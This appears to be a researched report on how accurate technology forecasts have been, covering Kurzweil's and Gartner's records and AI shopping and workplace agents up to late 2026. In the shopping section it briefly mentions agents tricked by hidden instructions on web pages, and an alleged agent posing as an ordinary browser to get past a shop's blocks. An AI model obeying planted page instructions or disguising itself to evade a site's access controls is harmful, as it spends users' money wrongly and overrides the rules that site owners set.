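In the mid-1980s, Conrad Berenson and Steven Schnaars studied a sample of market growth forecasts from the previous 20 years and found that fewer than one in four had come true, according to Influencer Relations' *No Alternative To Megamistakes?* They blamed forecasters for admiring the technology and neglecting the basic features of the market. In the late 1960s, for example, forecasters expected 100,000 of AT&T's picture telephones to be in use by 1975, but customers saw little reason to pay extra to see the person they were calling. Schnaars made an exception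 for computers, where even boastful forecasts had often come true.

Fye and colleagues (2013), in *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts*, counted a forecast as successful if the event happened within 30% of the forecast's length on either side of the predicted date. For example, a forecast made in 2000 for 2010 would succeed if the event happened between 2007 and 2013. Forecasts of up to ten years succeeded 38–39% of the time, and longer ones only 14% of the time, even though their window was wider.

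Of the nine features that Fye and colleagues examined, only a forecast's time horizon and method had a statistically significant effect on its accuracy. Quantitative methods, such as extending a trend, were best at predicting when something would happen, while expert judgement was best at predicting whether it would happen at all.

They also found that forecasters were as likely to expect an event too late as too early. In the Forum's survey, by contrast, nearly every error was predicting too much, too soon. Both findings can be true because timing errors can only be measured for events that have happened. Forecasts of events that never happen are left out, so the timing errors can balance even when the forecasts as a whole are too optimistic.

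*Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon* (Kott and Perconti, 2018) reports the highest accuracy rate from outside graders. It covers 81 forecasts for 2020 from works of the 1990s, including a magazine article, a think-tank report and a novel. Ten senior US Army scientists graded the forecasts within their expertise, giving partial credit for those that were partly right. The average score was 76%. Forecasts about information, such as sensors and electronic warfare, averaged 87%, and those about weapons, armour and vehicles 65%.

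Kott and Perconti set a much easier test than market forecasters face. They counted a technology if any country had a fully tested system, a company was selling it, or somebody was using it experimentally. They deliberately didn't require an army to have adopted it, because armies often wait for a war before buying new equipment. Both also held senior posts at the Army's research laboratory, which uses such forecasts, and the graders worked for the Army too. However, the grading took place about two years before the 2020 deadline. That could lower the score for technologies that arrived just before the deadline, but raise it for the few forecasts that a technology, such as a laser weapon on a vehicle or aircraft, would not be available by then.

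### Why the rates differ so much

In most of these studies, accuracy varied by topic. Albright found that forecasts about computing and communications were more accurate than those about other fields, Kott and Perconti found that forecasts about information technology were more accurate than those about weapons, and Fye and colleagues found that forecasts about computers and robots were more accurate than others. But this advantage applies mainly to forecasts of what machines can do. The futurist Patrick Dixon, for example, was roughly right that telephone lines would get cheaper, but wrongly concluded that homes would have many of them.

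Forecasts are usually less accurate over longer horizons, as the fall from 38% to 14% shows. Kott and Perconti's forecasts covered 20 years or more and still scored 76%, probably because the technology only had to exist by a deadline, which is a far easier test than arriving near a particular year. A laser-guided shell that was ready in 2005 counted as a success for 2020, while Fye and colleagues would have counted a 20-year forecast as a failure if its event arrived 15 years early.

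Vague forecasts leave more to the grader's judgment. Albright's experts disagreed most about ambiguous items such as "new techniques for keeping physically fit," which almost any new exercise class would satisfy. Kott and Perconti threw out statements too vague to assess, which probably raised the quality of the list. They then removed qualifications such as "if sufficient progress is made" from the statements they kept, which made the forecasters look more certain than they were.

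Forecasters can also score highly by making easy predictions, and none of these studies measures difficulty well. Muehlhauser points out that nobody in 1967 asked other experts to rate the same 100 innovations, so we can't tell whether 45% was impressive. The economist Bryan Caplan has a perfect record in a review by the software engineer Dan Luu (2022), mostly because he makes cautious bets against people with extreme views.

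### Kurzweil's 86% and Luu's 7%

The inventor Ray Kurzweil's record shows how much a forecaster's score depends on the grader. In *How My Predictions Are Faring* (2010), he reviewed 147 predictions for 2009 from his book *The Age of Spiritual Machines*. He judged 115 entirely correct and 12 "essentially correct", or 86% combined, with 17 partially correct and three wrong. The number of predictions also depends on how the grader divides up the text. An earlier self-assessment, quoted in IEEE Spectrum's *Ray Kurzweil's Slippery Futurism*, rated 89 of 108 predictions from the same book "entirely correct".

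Kurzweil interpreted his predictions generously. He had predicted that personal computers would commonly be embedded in clothing and jewellery, and counted this as correct because people clipped iPods to their sleeves and carried devices in their pockets. When he checked his prediction that most portable computers would have no keyboard, he counted cameras and music players as computers. He rated predictions "essentially correct" when he thought they were only a few years from coming true, arguing that the book had made its predictions by decade.

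Outside graders were harsher. *Assessing Kurzweil* (Armstrong, 2013) divided the book's predictions for 2009 into 172 statements and had volunteers rate them. In one group of nine, 42% of the ratings were "true" or "weakly true" and 46% were "false" or "weakly false". In a separate group, which rated the same statements on the same five-point scale, the figures were 30% and 57%.

Luu found a much lower rate, with four correct predictions out of 59, or 7%. He said that including some doubtful cases would make it seven out of 62, or 11%. He graded the predictions as written and counted a near miss as a miss. The correct ones were mostly dull, such as the continued spread of cochlear implants.

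The 86% and the 7% describe different predictions, though people often compare them. Kurzweil's 86% covers 147 predictions for 2009, all from one book. Luu's 7% covers a Wikipedia list that begins with a voice-activated typewriter due in 1985 and also includes predictions for 2019. In *Ed Zitron's AI prediction track record* (2026), Luu mistakenly writes that the 7% applies to the "exact predictions" behind the 86%. The volunteers' 30–42% is the better figure to compare with Kurzweil's own, because the volunteers assessed the same chapter of predictions and had no stake in the result. But Luu fairly objects that volunteers in Armstrong's project could skip statements, so a few enthusiastic graders could have a large influence on the total.

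Self-assessments by other futurists look much like Kurzweil's. The blog post *more on technological forecasting accuracy* reports that its author graded a set of forecasts for 2025 that he had worked on in the 1990s as 66% correct and 22% essentially correct, for a total of 88%. Forecasters know what they meant, which helps when the wording is unclear, but they can also choose the meaning that came true.

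Grading a sceptic raises the same problems. Luu's 2026 article found that nearly all the predictions it checked by the AI critic Ed Zitron were wrong. In November 2024 Zitron called Meta "kind of a dying company", but its revenue grew by 22% in 2025. He also dismissed Google's goal of 500 million users for its Gemini assistant as wildly unrealistic, and Gemini reached 750 million by the deadline. Luu left out Zitron's prediction that OpenAI would collapse or raise much more money, because almost any outcome would satisfy it. The article is a reason for caution about one confident sceptic, but it can't show how often sceptics in general are wrong, because Luu found the predictions by asking ChatGPT for a list.

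### Twenty years of hype cycles

Gartner has also published a chart every year since 1995 that places emerging technologies on a curve called the hype cycle. On this curve, a new technology first attracts excessive enthusiasm, then disappoints people, and finally spreads as they learn what it is good for. Each placement is therefore an implied forecast. A technology at the peak, for example, should soon disappoint people and later recover.

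The investor Michael Mullany could find no review of how these charts had turned out, so he wrote one, *8 Lessons from 20 Years of Hype Cycles* (2016). The technologies on the first chart had very different outcomes. Object-oriented programming, a way of organising software, became so common that people stopped remarking on it. "Emergent computing" disappeared from public discussion. Speech recognition seemed nearly ready in 1995 but took decades longer.

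Of more than 200 technologies on Gartner's Hype Cycle charts, Mullany found only a handful that Gartner had spotted early and that then moved along the curve roughly as predicted. About 50 appeared for only one year. Some important technologies never appeared, or appeared only after they had succeeded.

A technology that disappears from the chart hasn't necessarily failed, since Gartner may have renamed it or needed the space. The review also can't give a hit rate like Albright's, because "disappointment" has no unit of measurement. But it does weaken the common argument that disappointment is a normal stage before success. Most of the technologies on the chart did not go through the stages in order, so a slump is little help in predicting whether a recovery will follow. Mullany's missing technologies also show that forecasters can fail to predict a technology at all, an error the other studies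 don't count. Kott and Perconti acknowledge that they left out military technologies that arrived unpredicted.

### A range for each kind of forecast

Separate base-rate ranges for different kinds of forecast are defensible, but no single rate fits all of these results. The ranges below are judgements based on the studies, and they apply to public forecasts, which are bolder than most forecasts.

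| Kind of forecast | Main evidence | Reasonable range |
|---|---|---|
| A stated share of people or spending will move to a new technology by a date | None to two of the Forum's 13 adoption items; under a quarter of growth-market forecasts | 5–25% |
| An event will happen close to a stated year, up to ten years ahead | 38–39% in Fye and colleagues | 30–40% |
| An event will happen close to a stated year, more than ten years ahead | 14% in Fye and colleagues | 10–20% |
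| A computing, communications or sensing technology will exist by a distant date | About 80% in Albright; 87% in Kott and Perconti | 70–85% |
| Another kind of technology will exist by a distant date | Under 50% in Albright; 65% in Kott and Perconti | 40–65% |
| A striking "first" will happen by a date | One to six of the Forum's eight firsts | 10–75%, depending on the wording |
| A number that nobody measures will reach some level | Nine of Gartner's ten predictions | No usable rate |

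The range for adoption is low partly because a forecast has to get both the size and the date right. Some of the forecasts that missed will come true late, so a reader who doesn't care about the date could reasonably use a higher range. The range for computing technologies that only have to exist is below 87% because the graders in that study gave partial credit and set an easy test.

Judging by the same table, a sceptic who predicts that a new technology will fall short of a stated share by a stated date starts with about a 75–95% chance of being right. Those odds don't apply to a prediction that the technology will never reach that share, because these studies only show what happened by the deadline.

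## AI agents for consumers: search, apps and shopping

Companies that make AI agents expect people to use the internet through agents and to need search engines, apps and online shops less. That would be a platform shift, because other firms would have to build for agents in order to reach customers. Most forecasts that give a date are for 2030, but a much-quoted one about search engines is for the end of 2026.

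### Gartner's forecast for search engines

In February 2024, Gartner (2024) predicted that "by 2026, traditional search engine volume will drop 25%" because people would ask chatbots instead, and that search advertising would lose market share to chatbots. The forecast does not specify a starting year, how to measure volume, or what counts as "traditional".

Gartner's prediction looked bold at the time. TheWrap's *Will Search Engine Traffic Really Drop 25% by 2026, As Gartner Predicts?* pointed out that Microsoft's Bing had added a chatbot in 2023 and gained hardly any market share. But in a poll of search marketers reported in Search Engine Roundtable's *Only 20% Of SEOs Think Search Volume Won't Change By 2026* (2024), only a fifth expected search volume to stay the same, though some of the others may have expected it to rise.

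According to Xinhua's *Alphabet reports rising Q3 revenue, falling net income* (2026), Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said in October that search queries were growing at their fastest annual rate in five years. Google doesn't publish the number of queries, so outsiders can't check this. But Google handles roughly nine in ten searches worldwide, so if its volume grew at all, total searches could not have fallen by 25%, even if every other search engine had lost all its users.

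The advertising half of the forecast hasn't done much better. Google's search revenue grew by 19% in the first quarter of 2026 (Pichai, 2026, *Q1 2026 earnings call*), by 17% in the second and by 12% in the third. Growth in clicks on Google's ads slowed too, with clicks up by 11% over nine months but by 8% in the third quarter (Rijo, 2026, *Google ad clicks gain 8% in Q3*). Chatbots may be starting to take some of this business, but paid search accounted for 31.5% of US online retail revenue on Cyber Monday, a slightly larger share than a year before (Adobe, 2026, *U.S. Cyber Monday Hits Record $15.6 Billion Online*).

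Gartner's forecast of a 25% fall in traditional search is a miss. Gartner argued that people would take their questions elsewhere, but they mostly took them to Google. The best defence of the forecast is that a search with an AI answer may not count as traditional, in which case traditional search may have fallen by far more than 25%. Google now puts AI-written summaries above many results and offers AI Mode, a version of search that works like a chatbot. AI Mode has passed a billion monthly users, according to TechWyse's *68% of U.S. Google Searches Ended Without a Click in Early 2026*. The forecast would become a late hit only if total search volume, including searches with AI answers, fell 25% by the end of 2028.

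### Why queries, clicks and chatbot use disagree

Website owners have good reason to feel that search has collapsed. SparkToro's *Less than One Third of Google Searches Still Send a Click* reports that 68% of US Google searches in early 2026 ended without a click, up from about 60% in 2024. The share that produced a click therefore fell by about a fifth, from about 40% to 32%.

If 100 searches in 2024 produced 40 clicks, and people searched 10% more in 2026, those 110 searches would produce 35 clicks at the new rate of about 32 per 100. Google could accurately report growth in searches while websites accurately reported losing an eighth of their clicks.

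Chatbot use can grow without taking anything from search. People ask chatbots to write emails and explain homework, which they seldom asked of a search engine, and someone planning a holiday may use both. Kanchwala reports in *'Google's AI Push Is Lifting Search'* that AI Mode queries are about three times as long as ordinary ones, so some of them are probably questions that people wouldn't have typed into a search box. Google's Gemini app had a billion users by October, according to Xinhua, which doesn't say over what period Google counts them. But chatbot use isn't rising on every measure. Search Engine Journal summarised data from the research company Datos showing that ChatGPT's share of desktop users in the EU and UK fell by at least four percentage points.

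The click figures are shaky. In the Datos data, 40% of US searches in June led to a website outside Google, while *Google Search Sends 23% Of Queries To The Open Web* (Southern, 2026) reported 23%. Estimates of searches without a click run from 22% to 68%, according to *Explaining zero-click search* (Rijo, 2026). SparkToro's figure, at the top of that range, leaves out Google's mobile app and assumes that two-thirds of searches happen on phones, according to Search Engine Land.

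Goodwin (2026), in *Google Position 1 CTR fell 44% in 2026*, reports that the click rate of Google's top result fell by 88% on desktop computers but by only 3% on phones. This difference is odd enough to distrust, because people are unlikely to have changed their habits that much on one device and not the other. Google may have changed the desktop page, or the count may be wrong.

Even so, every recent comparison points to fewer clicks per search. A publisher who read Gartner's forecast in 2024 as a warning of fewer visitors would have prepared for roughly the right problem.

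### App stores inside ChatGPT

OpenAI has tried three times to make ChatGPT a place where other companies offer their services. In March 2023 it announced plugins, which let ChatGPT use services such as Expedia, Instacart and OpenTable. Developers built about a thousand of them. That May the start-up founder Raza Habib met OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and published notes. According to the notes, Altman already thought that plugins, apart from web browsing, had not found a market, and that companies that had thought they wanted their apps inside ChatGPT really wanted to add ChatGPT to their own products. OpenAI closed plugins in April 2024.

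By then it had opened the GPT Store, a directory of customised versions of ChatGPT. OpenAI said at the launch in January 2024 that users had already made more than 3 million of them. Like Facebook's count of Messenger bots, that number measures supply. Many of these "GPTs" were little more than instructions and some uploaded files, so a user could often get the same result by writing a longer request.

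In October 2025 OpenAI introduced apps inside ChatGPT, with Spotify, Zillow and Booking.com among the first partners. An app can show a map or a playlist in the conversation, which plugins couldn't do well. OpenAI still offers these apps, and Target has joined as a partner. But OpenAI hasn't published enough usage data to show whether people now use ChatGPT for things they used to do in separate apps.

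### The AI Pin and the R1

Two start-ups went further in 2024 and sold devices built around an AI assistant. Humane's AI Pin was a $699 badge with a camera, a microphone and a projector that displayed text on the wearer's palm, and it required a $24 monthly subscription. Humane hoped to sell 100,000 in the first year. By August it had shipped about 10,000, and The Verge reported that returns were outpacing new sales. HP bought most of Humane's remaining assets for $116 million in February 2025, and the pins' online services shut down ten days later.

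Rabbit's R1 was a $199 handheld that was supposed to learn to operate people's apps for them. It sold more than 100,000 units, ten times as many as the Pin. But that September, a press report put daily users at about 5,000.

Within days of the R1's release, a journalist got its software running on an ordinary Android phone, which suggested that the R1 could have been an app. Like Apple's Newton, both products were an extra device to carry, and a phone already did most of what they offered.

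### Agents that use a browser

OpenAI released its first browser agent, Operator, in January 2025 to subscribers paying $200 a month. It replaced Operator that July with ChatGPT agent, which it said could plan a Japanese breakfast for four and buy the ingredients. Perplexity, an AI search company, launched a browser called Comet with an agent built in, and OpenAI followed with its own browser, Atlas.

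A browser agent looks at a page, decides what to click or type, does it and looks again. It needs no help from the shop. An agent can instead use a protocol, an agreed format for sending orders directly to the shop's checkout. This leaves less room for mistakes, but it works only where the shop has installed it. OpenAI launched its version, Instant Checkout, in September 2025 with sellers on Etsy, and promised to add more than a million Shopify merchants. In March 2026 it scaled this back, letting merchants take payment on their own pages while it concentrated on helping people find products. ChatGPT still places orders by protocol at some shops, and in November OpenAI introduced a "Wallet" from which agents can pay within limits that the customer sets.

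Meta overtook these earlier efforts with Muse, a free agent launched in September 2026. *Meta's Muse Won Black Friday* (Faisal, 2026) puts its downloads at 20 million by the end of November. OpenAI also announced rival agents, called "dots", in September, according to *What to know before using AI agents for Black Friday shopping* (Bisaha, 2026).

Forter's *Agentic BFCM* (2026) gives the best breakdown of shopping orders by AI agent. Forter sells fraud prevention to online shops and counts the orders that agents place with them. In the week of Black Friday, Muse placed 53% of these orders, xAI's Grok 19%, ChatGPT 18% and ChatGPT Agent 2%.

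Muse also changed how agents buy. The share of agent orders placed through shops' ordinary pages, rather than through protocols, rose from 15% in early September to 80% by late November. Unlike Telescript and the Semantic Web, buying through ordinary pages requires no extra work from shops, though they still have to allow agents on their sites.

### What shoppers did in November 2026

Very different numbers for "AI shopping" circulated after Black Friday, mostly because they counted different things.

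| What the figure counts | Late November 2026 |
|---|---|
| Shoppers who used AI to help them choose | Over half on Black Friday |
| Sales that AI influenced in some way | $75.8 billion for the week (a forecast) |
| Visits to shops from a link in a chatbot | Under 1% of retailers' traffic |
| Orders that an agent placed | $20 million through Stripe in four days |

The $75.8 billion figure in Agile Brand Guide's *Salesforce Data* (2026) comes from Salesforce, which sells AI agents to retailers. It is larger than the $48.6 billion that Adobe counted for all US online spending that week, so it presumably covers other countries too. It is also almost 4,000 times Stripe's figure. It reflects advice to shoppers rather than purchases made by agents, so it is not evidence that agents are doing the shopping.

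Visits to shops from AI services are growing quickly and are worth more than other visits. Adobe found that on Cyber Monday they were up 91% on the year before, were 72% more likely than other visits to end in a purchase, and brought in about twice as much revenue each. Adobe's two-year growth figure of 1,373% implies that visits had risen by about 670% the year before, so growth has slowed.

AI assistants still supply only a small share of retailers' traffic, less than 1% according to an analysis by the consultancy Bain cited in *Black Friday will put AI shopping agents to the test* (Wahba, 2026). If that share held on Cyber Monday, these visits produced at most about 2% of online revenue, or some $300 million. Retailers would have earned part of that anyway, because people who click through from a chatbot have often already decided what to buy.

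Purchases by agents were far smaller. *AI Is Supposed to be the Future of Shopping* (Landymore, 2026) reports that the payment company Stripe recorded $20 million in agent orders from Black Friday to Cyber Monday. Stripe had processed $40 billion in all payments over the same days a year earlier, which would make the agents' share about 0.05%. *More Than Half Of Shoppers Used AI On Black Friday* (Manic, 2026) puts agents' share of orders at one in 6,150, or 0.016%. Forter found that the average agent order was worth $218, against $98 for a direct purchase, so 0.016% of orders would be about 0.04% of spending, close to the share calculated from Stripe's figures.

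Huxiu's *美国黑五消费* (2026) gives a much higher estimate, which it credits to Forter, that agents accounted for 0.4% of orders and 0.2% of spending. Those percentages don't fit Forter's own figures for order size. If agents' orders were more than twice as large as usual, 0.4% of orders should make up about 0.9% of spending. The true figure could well be higher than Stripe's, since Stripe's data cover only some agents and shops. By all of these estimates, people placed more than 99% of orders themselves.

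Forter counted 197 times as many agent orders as in the 2025 season, and agent spending through Stripe reached 115 times its September 1 level, according to FinWave Japan's *Stripe、BFCMのAIエージェント購買額は9月1日比115倍 小売・旅行が中心* (2026). But Stripe's starting level was tens of thousands of dollars a day, which a single busy shop could take in.

More encouragingly for Stripe, 41% of the people who bought through agents over the weekend were doing so for the first time, and the other 59% had done so before. Ernie Tedeschi, Stripe's head of economic research, called agent shopping "a three-month-old technology" and said its users seemed to be returning. Most people who tried a Messenger bot in 2016, or shopping by Alexa in 2018, reportedly did not use it again.

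### The obstacles between an agent and a purchase

An agent asked to buy a television first needs access to a shop's website. An agent that controls a browser looks much like the bots used by resellers and fraudsters, which shops have spent years learning to block. The security company Cheq reported that traffic from agents rose a hundredfold before the holidays (cited in Angelo, 2026, *Ecommerce confronts AI shopping agents ahead of holiday season*). Visa and the network company Cloudflare offer ways for an agent to sign its requests, so that a shop can tell whose agent it is.

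Identifying an agent to a shop helps only if the shop wants agents. Amazon sued Perplexity in November 2025, alleging that Comet's agent had posed as an ordinary browser to shop on Amazon's site, and Amazon has since blocked Muse. Amazon has its own shopping assistant to protect, and it also sells advertising. Marketplace's *AI agents that shop for you are changing how retail advertising works* (2026) reports that agents are less susceptible to ads designed for people. Walmart and Target chose to work with Google and OpenAI instead. Target's chief executive, Michael Fiddelke, told analysts in November that agents still accounted for only a small amount of sales.

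The agent then has to log in, because many purchases need an account. A customer who gives the agent a password also gives it access to saved cards, addresses and past orders. If the shop texts a code to the customer's phone, the customer has to stop and help, which removes some of the benefit of using an agent.

Shopping agents often fail to find a suitable product. Visa tested 22 agents this autumn by sending each on 15 shopping trips for a TV, a laptop or a hair appliance. Only 57% of the trips ended in a suitable purchase or suggestion, Wahba reports. Many agents misread what the shopper wanted or failed to ask an obvious question, such as whether the TV had to work with a games console. These were ordinary household goods, so agents would probably do worse on harder requests.

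An agent needs permission to make payments. A spending limit like the one in OpenAI's Wallet serves the same purpose as a Telescript "permit". It stops an agent from spending $5,000 by mistake, but not from buying the wrong $500 television.

Someone has to pay for that error. Card companies and banks have long separated purchases that a customer authorised from those a thief made. A wrong purchase by an authorised agent fits neither category well, and the question is harder still when hidden instructions on a web page trick the agent. TechCrunch reported in November that more banks were telling customers who use agents that they would have to bear any losses themselves, even after a hack. It is not surprising, then, that only 23% of adults trust AI with a transaction, although 54% have used it for some shopping task, as Wahba reports.

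The last obstacle is checking. Say a purchase takes *T* minutes by hand, the agent gets it right with probability *p*, and the customer spends *s* minutes on instructing the agent and checking its choice. If the customer has to start again after each failure, the agent takes *s* + (1 − *p*)*T* minutes of the customer's time on average. It saves time only when

*s* < *pT*.

At Visa's 57%, a customer who would take 40 minutes to choose a television has up to 23 minutes to instruct the agent and check its work, but less than two minutes for a dog food reorder that would take three. The formula also makes the agent look more useful than it is, because it assumes that the customer notices every mistake before delivery.

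This fits what people bought. Travel made up over 40% of agent spending through Stripe in early and mid-November, before retail overtook it on Black Friday, and the average travel order in Forter's data was $509. Huxiu is harsher, arguing that online shops have already made paying easy and that the slow part is deciding what to buy. A chatbot can help with that and leave the purchase to the customer.

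### Trillions of dollars by 2030

In October 2025 McKinsey estimated that agents could "orchestrate" up to $1 trillion of US retail revenue by 2030, and $3–5 trillion worldwide. Americans spent about $1.2 trillion online in 2025, so the estimate makes sense only if "orchestrate" includes purchases an agent only helped with. Under that definition, someone checking the estimate in 2030 could choose between numbers as far apart as Salesforce's and Stripe's.

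Morgan Stanley's forecast is easier to test. The bank expected agents to account for $190–385 billion of US online spending by 2030, or 10–20% of the total. If their share is now 0.4%, the highest current estimate, it would have to grow 25-fold to reach 10%, slightly more than doubling every year for four years. If it is one order in 6,150, it would have to grow about fivefold every year. Agent shopping has recently grown much faster than either rate, but only from a negligible base.

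| Forecast | Evidence so far | Grade |
|---|---|---|
| Gartner, 2024: search engine volume falls 25% by 2026 | Google's queries are growing | Miss |
| Humane: 100,000 AI Pins in the first year | About 10,000 shipped by August 2024 | Miss |
| Wahba, November 2026: a "dress rehearsal" for shopping agents, not a debut | Under 1% of orders | Hit |
| Morgan Stanley: 10–20% of US online spending by 2030 | At most 0.4% of orders | Not yet due |
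| McKinsey: up to $1 trillion in the US by 2030 | No agreed way to count | Not yet due, unscorable as worded |

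## AI agents at work

AI agents have spread much further in software development than in shopping. *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and Chui, 2026) reports from a McKinsey survey that about a fifth of organisations are "scaling" coding agents (putting them into wide use), whereas agents still place well under 1% of online orders. Company heads expected agents to take on much of the rest of office work, and some of their forecasts have now reached their target dates.

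### Agents join the workforce, 2025

In January 2025, Sam Altman wrote that OpenAI believed the first AI agents might "join the workforce" that year and "materially change the output of companies," according to HR Grapevine's *OpenAI CEO* (2025). Kevin Weil, OpenAI's product chief, made a more specific forecast, quoted in Newport's *Why Didn’t AI “Join the Workforce” in 2025?*, that ChatGPT would start "doing things in the real world for you" in 2025, such as filling out paperwork and booking hotel rooms.

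Newport argues that this didn't happen. Programmers had capable agents in OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code, but nobody produced an equivalent for other kinds of work. In one of his examples, ChatGPT agent spent 14 minutes trying and failing to pick a value from a drop-down menu on a property website.

Altman's forecast can't be judged right or wrong, because he wrote "may" and didn't define "materially". At least some workplaces were using agents, since 27% of large organisations in McKinsey's 2025 survey said they were scaling them. But little more than a third of all respondents attributed any profit to AI of any kind, and that share hasn't changed since. A software company could reasonably say the forecast came true, but most other companies would disagree.

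At Salesforce's 2024 conference, chief executive Marc Benioff said the company's vision was "to empower one billion agents with Agentforce by the end of 2025," according to Salesforce's *Dreamforce 2024*. Agentforce is Salesforce's product for building agents. Salesforce has roughly 150,000 customers, so each would have needed more than 6,000 agents on average, and the company doesn't seem to have announced anything close to that. The forecast was wrong, unless each conversation an agent holds at the same time counts as a separate agent. Benioff's wording also suggests it was more a sales target than a prediction.

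Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, thought the industry was predicting too much. In an October 2025 interview with Patel, *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*, he preferred to call this "the decade of agents." By an agent he meant something like an employee or an intern. He said the agents of the time couldn't do an employee's job because they weren't intelligent enough, were bad at operating a computer and couldn't remember what someone had told them. Karpathy had made the same mistake in OpenAI's early years, when he worked on an agent that operated web pages with a keyboard and mouse. He now considers that project "way too early" because it had no language model to build on.

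Karpathy acknowledged that his ten-year estimate was an intuition, based on about 15 years of watching AI predictions succeed and fail. He was already using coding agents every day. Willison (2025), a programmer who had accepted 2025 as the year of agents just the day before, noticed that Karpathy defined "agent" differently, so both could be right. By the end of 2025, people regularly used software that completes multi-step tasks with tools, but they did not regularly use digital employees.

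### Gartner's forecasts in both directions

In June 2025, Gartner (2025) predicted that companies would cancel over 40% of their agent projects by the end of 2027 because of rising costs, unclear business value or inadequate risk controls. It also predicted that by 2028, agents would make at least 15% of day-to-day work decisions on their own, up from none in 2024, and 33% of business applications would include agents.

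Both sets of forecasts could come true. A company that tries ten agent projects, drops six and uses the other four in every department will have cancelled 60% of its projects but still moved a lot of work to agents. Trials of new software are fairly cheap, so a high cancellation rate may only mean that companies tried many projects.

The cancellation forecast will be hard to check even in 2028, because Gartner didn't define a project or say whether a pilot that quietly ends counts as cancelled. Sellers (2026), in *AI Agent Statistics*, reports that 71% of respondents say fewer than half of their department's agents reach long-term production. This may not support Gartner's forecast, since some of those agents may still be in testing and others may be small experiments that nobody would call projects.

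The forecast about decisions has a worse problem, because it doesn't define what counts as one decision. An agent that sorts a thousand support requests into folders has arguably made a thousand decisions, while a manager who spends a week choosing a new supplier has made one. Agents could make more than 15% of decisions by that count without making any important ones.

Two months later, Gartner (2025) predicted that 40% of business applications would include "task-specific" agents by the end of 2026, a larger share than in the June forecast and two years sooner. The two announcements use slightly different terms, but the same analyst, Anushree Verma, spoke for both, and the August one doesn't explain the change.

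The August forecast comes due in less than four weeks, and nobody seems to have published a count of how many business applications have agents. The forecast's wording in one passage is also "up to 40%", which would be true even if the share were 10%. Gartner distinguished agents from assistants, which depend on a person's input, and warned of "agent washing", where a company renames an assistant or chatbot as an agent. It estimated in June that only about 130 of the thousands of companies selling agents had real ones. A count based on product brochures might therefore pass 40% even if a count based on strict inspection fell far short. Either count would measure what vendors supply, and many customers may never switch the agents on.

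Gartner's boldest forecasts are for 2028, when it expects a third of "user experiences" to have moved from applications to agents. An employee might ask an agent to file an expense claim and never open the expenses software, which would be a platform shift. In October, Gartner (2025) added that agents would be intermediaries in 90% of purchases between businesses by 2028, worth over $15 trillion. Whether that proves correct will depend on how small a part an agent can play in a purchase and still count as an intermediary, as with McKinsey's forecast that agents would "orchestrate" retail sales.

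### How many organisations use agents

According to the U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026), between 17% and 20% of US businesses used AI from December 2025 to early May 2026. In McKinsey's survey, by contrast, nearly nine in ten respondents said their organisation regularly used it in at least one part of the business. The Census survey covers all kinds of employers, most of them small, while many of McKinsey's respondents work for companies with more than $1 billion in revenue.

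Weighting by company size makes a large difference even within one survey. In *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, Bonney, Breaux and colleagues (2026) analysed about 117,000 responses to the Census survey, which had a response rate of around 10%, and found that 18% of firms used AI but that those firms employed 32% of workers. For example, if nine firms have ten employees each, another has 910, and only the large firm uses AI, the adoption rate is 10% of firms but 91% by employment, even if only one person at that firm has ever used AI.

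The figure also depends on how the question is worded. Until November 2025 the Census Bureau asked whether a firm used AI in "producing goods or services", and since then it has asked about "any of its business functions" (Federal Reserve, 2026). A company that used a chatbot only to write advertisements might have answered "no" to the old question and "yes" to the new one. Surveys of individuals give even higher figures. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026) cites one in which about 41% of people used generative AI for work in November 2025.

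All of these figures cover AI in general. For agents, it helps to separate the stages a company goes through.

| Stage | What the survey measured | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Trying | US firms whose workers use any AI in their tasks | 23% |
| Investing, including pilots | Attendees of a Gartner webinar in January 2025 whose organisation had put money into agents | 61% |
| Running in production | Organisations that had deployed agents, in Gartner's 2026 survey of technology executives | 17% |
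| Running in production | Organisations with agents in production, in Genpact's 2026 survey | 79% |
| Scaling | Large organisations scaling agents in at least one function, in McKinsey's 2026 survey | 40% |
| Scaling | Smaller organisations in the same survey | 22% |
| Using throughout | Organisations using agents broadly and consistently, in Genpact's survey | 20% |
| Reorganising | Organisations that have finished changing how they operate, in Genpact's survey | 9% |

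The rows don't form a sequence, because the surveys asked different people at different times. Genpact's three figures are the most useful, since they come from the same respondents. EconoTimes' *Genpact Survey Finds AI Use Far Exceeds Financial Tracking* (2026) gives them as 79%, 20% and 9%. Either the first or the last could be reported as agent adoption in 2026. Genpact sells AI services to companies, so its respondents may be unusually keen on AI, but that can't explain the drop from 79% to 9%.

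Gartner's *What the 2026 Hype Cycle for Agentic AI Reveals* reports that 17% of organisations had deployed AI agents and over 60% expected to have done so within two years. Companies have become good at predicting their own AI use over shorter periods. TechInformed describes a paper by the US Bureau of Economic Analysis that compared what businesses expected with what they reported six months later. In 2023 they expected the share using AI to grow by more than a quarter, and it grew by 14%. In late 2025 just over 20% expected to be using AI within six months, and just over 21% were. But a six-month forecast of work already budgeted for is much safer than a forecast that the share of organisations with agents will more than triple in two years.

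So far, agents and other AI tools have changed individual work more than company results. Eighty per cent of McKinsey's respondents said AI had made them more productive, but only 37% attributed any operating profit to it, about the same as a year earlier. People may overrate their own productivity, or the time they save may go into work that earns the company nothing extra. Job losses have also been less common than expected. In 2025, 32% of respondents expected AI to reduce their organisation's workforce within a year, and only about half that share now report that it did. This year 39% expect a reduction. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* found in the Census data that AI had led to job cuts at only 2% of firms.

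### Why software came first

A coding agent reads the relevant files, edits them, runs the program's tests, reads any errors and tries again. The tests are small programs that check whether the software does what it should, such as putting a list of dates in the right order. Many software projects had thousands of tests before agents existed.

Tests make an unreliable agent much more useful. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p* and the tests catch every mistake, an agent that makes up to *k* independent attempts succeeds with probability

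1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ.

If each attempt has a 50% chance of success, five attempts have a 97% chance of producing at least one working version, but the agent needs tests to tell which versions work. The Messenger bots failed because they had no such check, so their errors built up over a conversation. Real agents do worse than the formula suggests because they often repeat the same mistake and tests catch only the errors that somebody thought of. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, agents' performance "drops substantially" when graders judge the work as a whole instead of relying on automatic checks.

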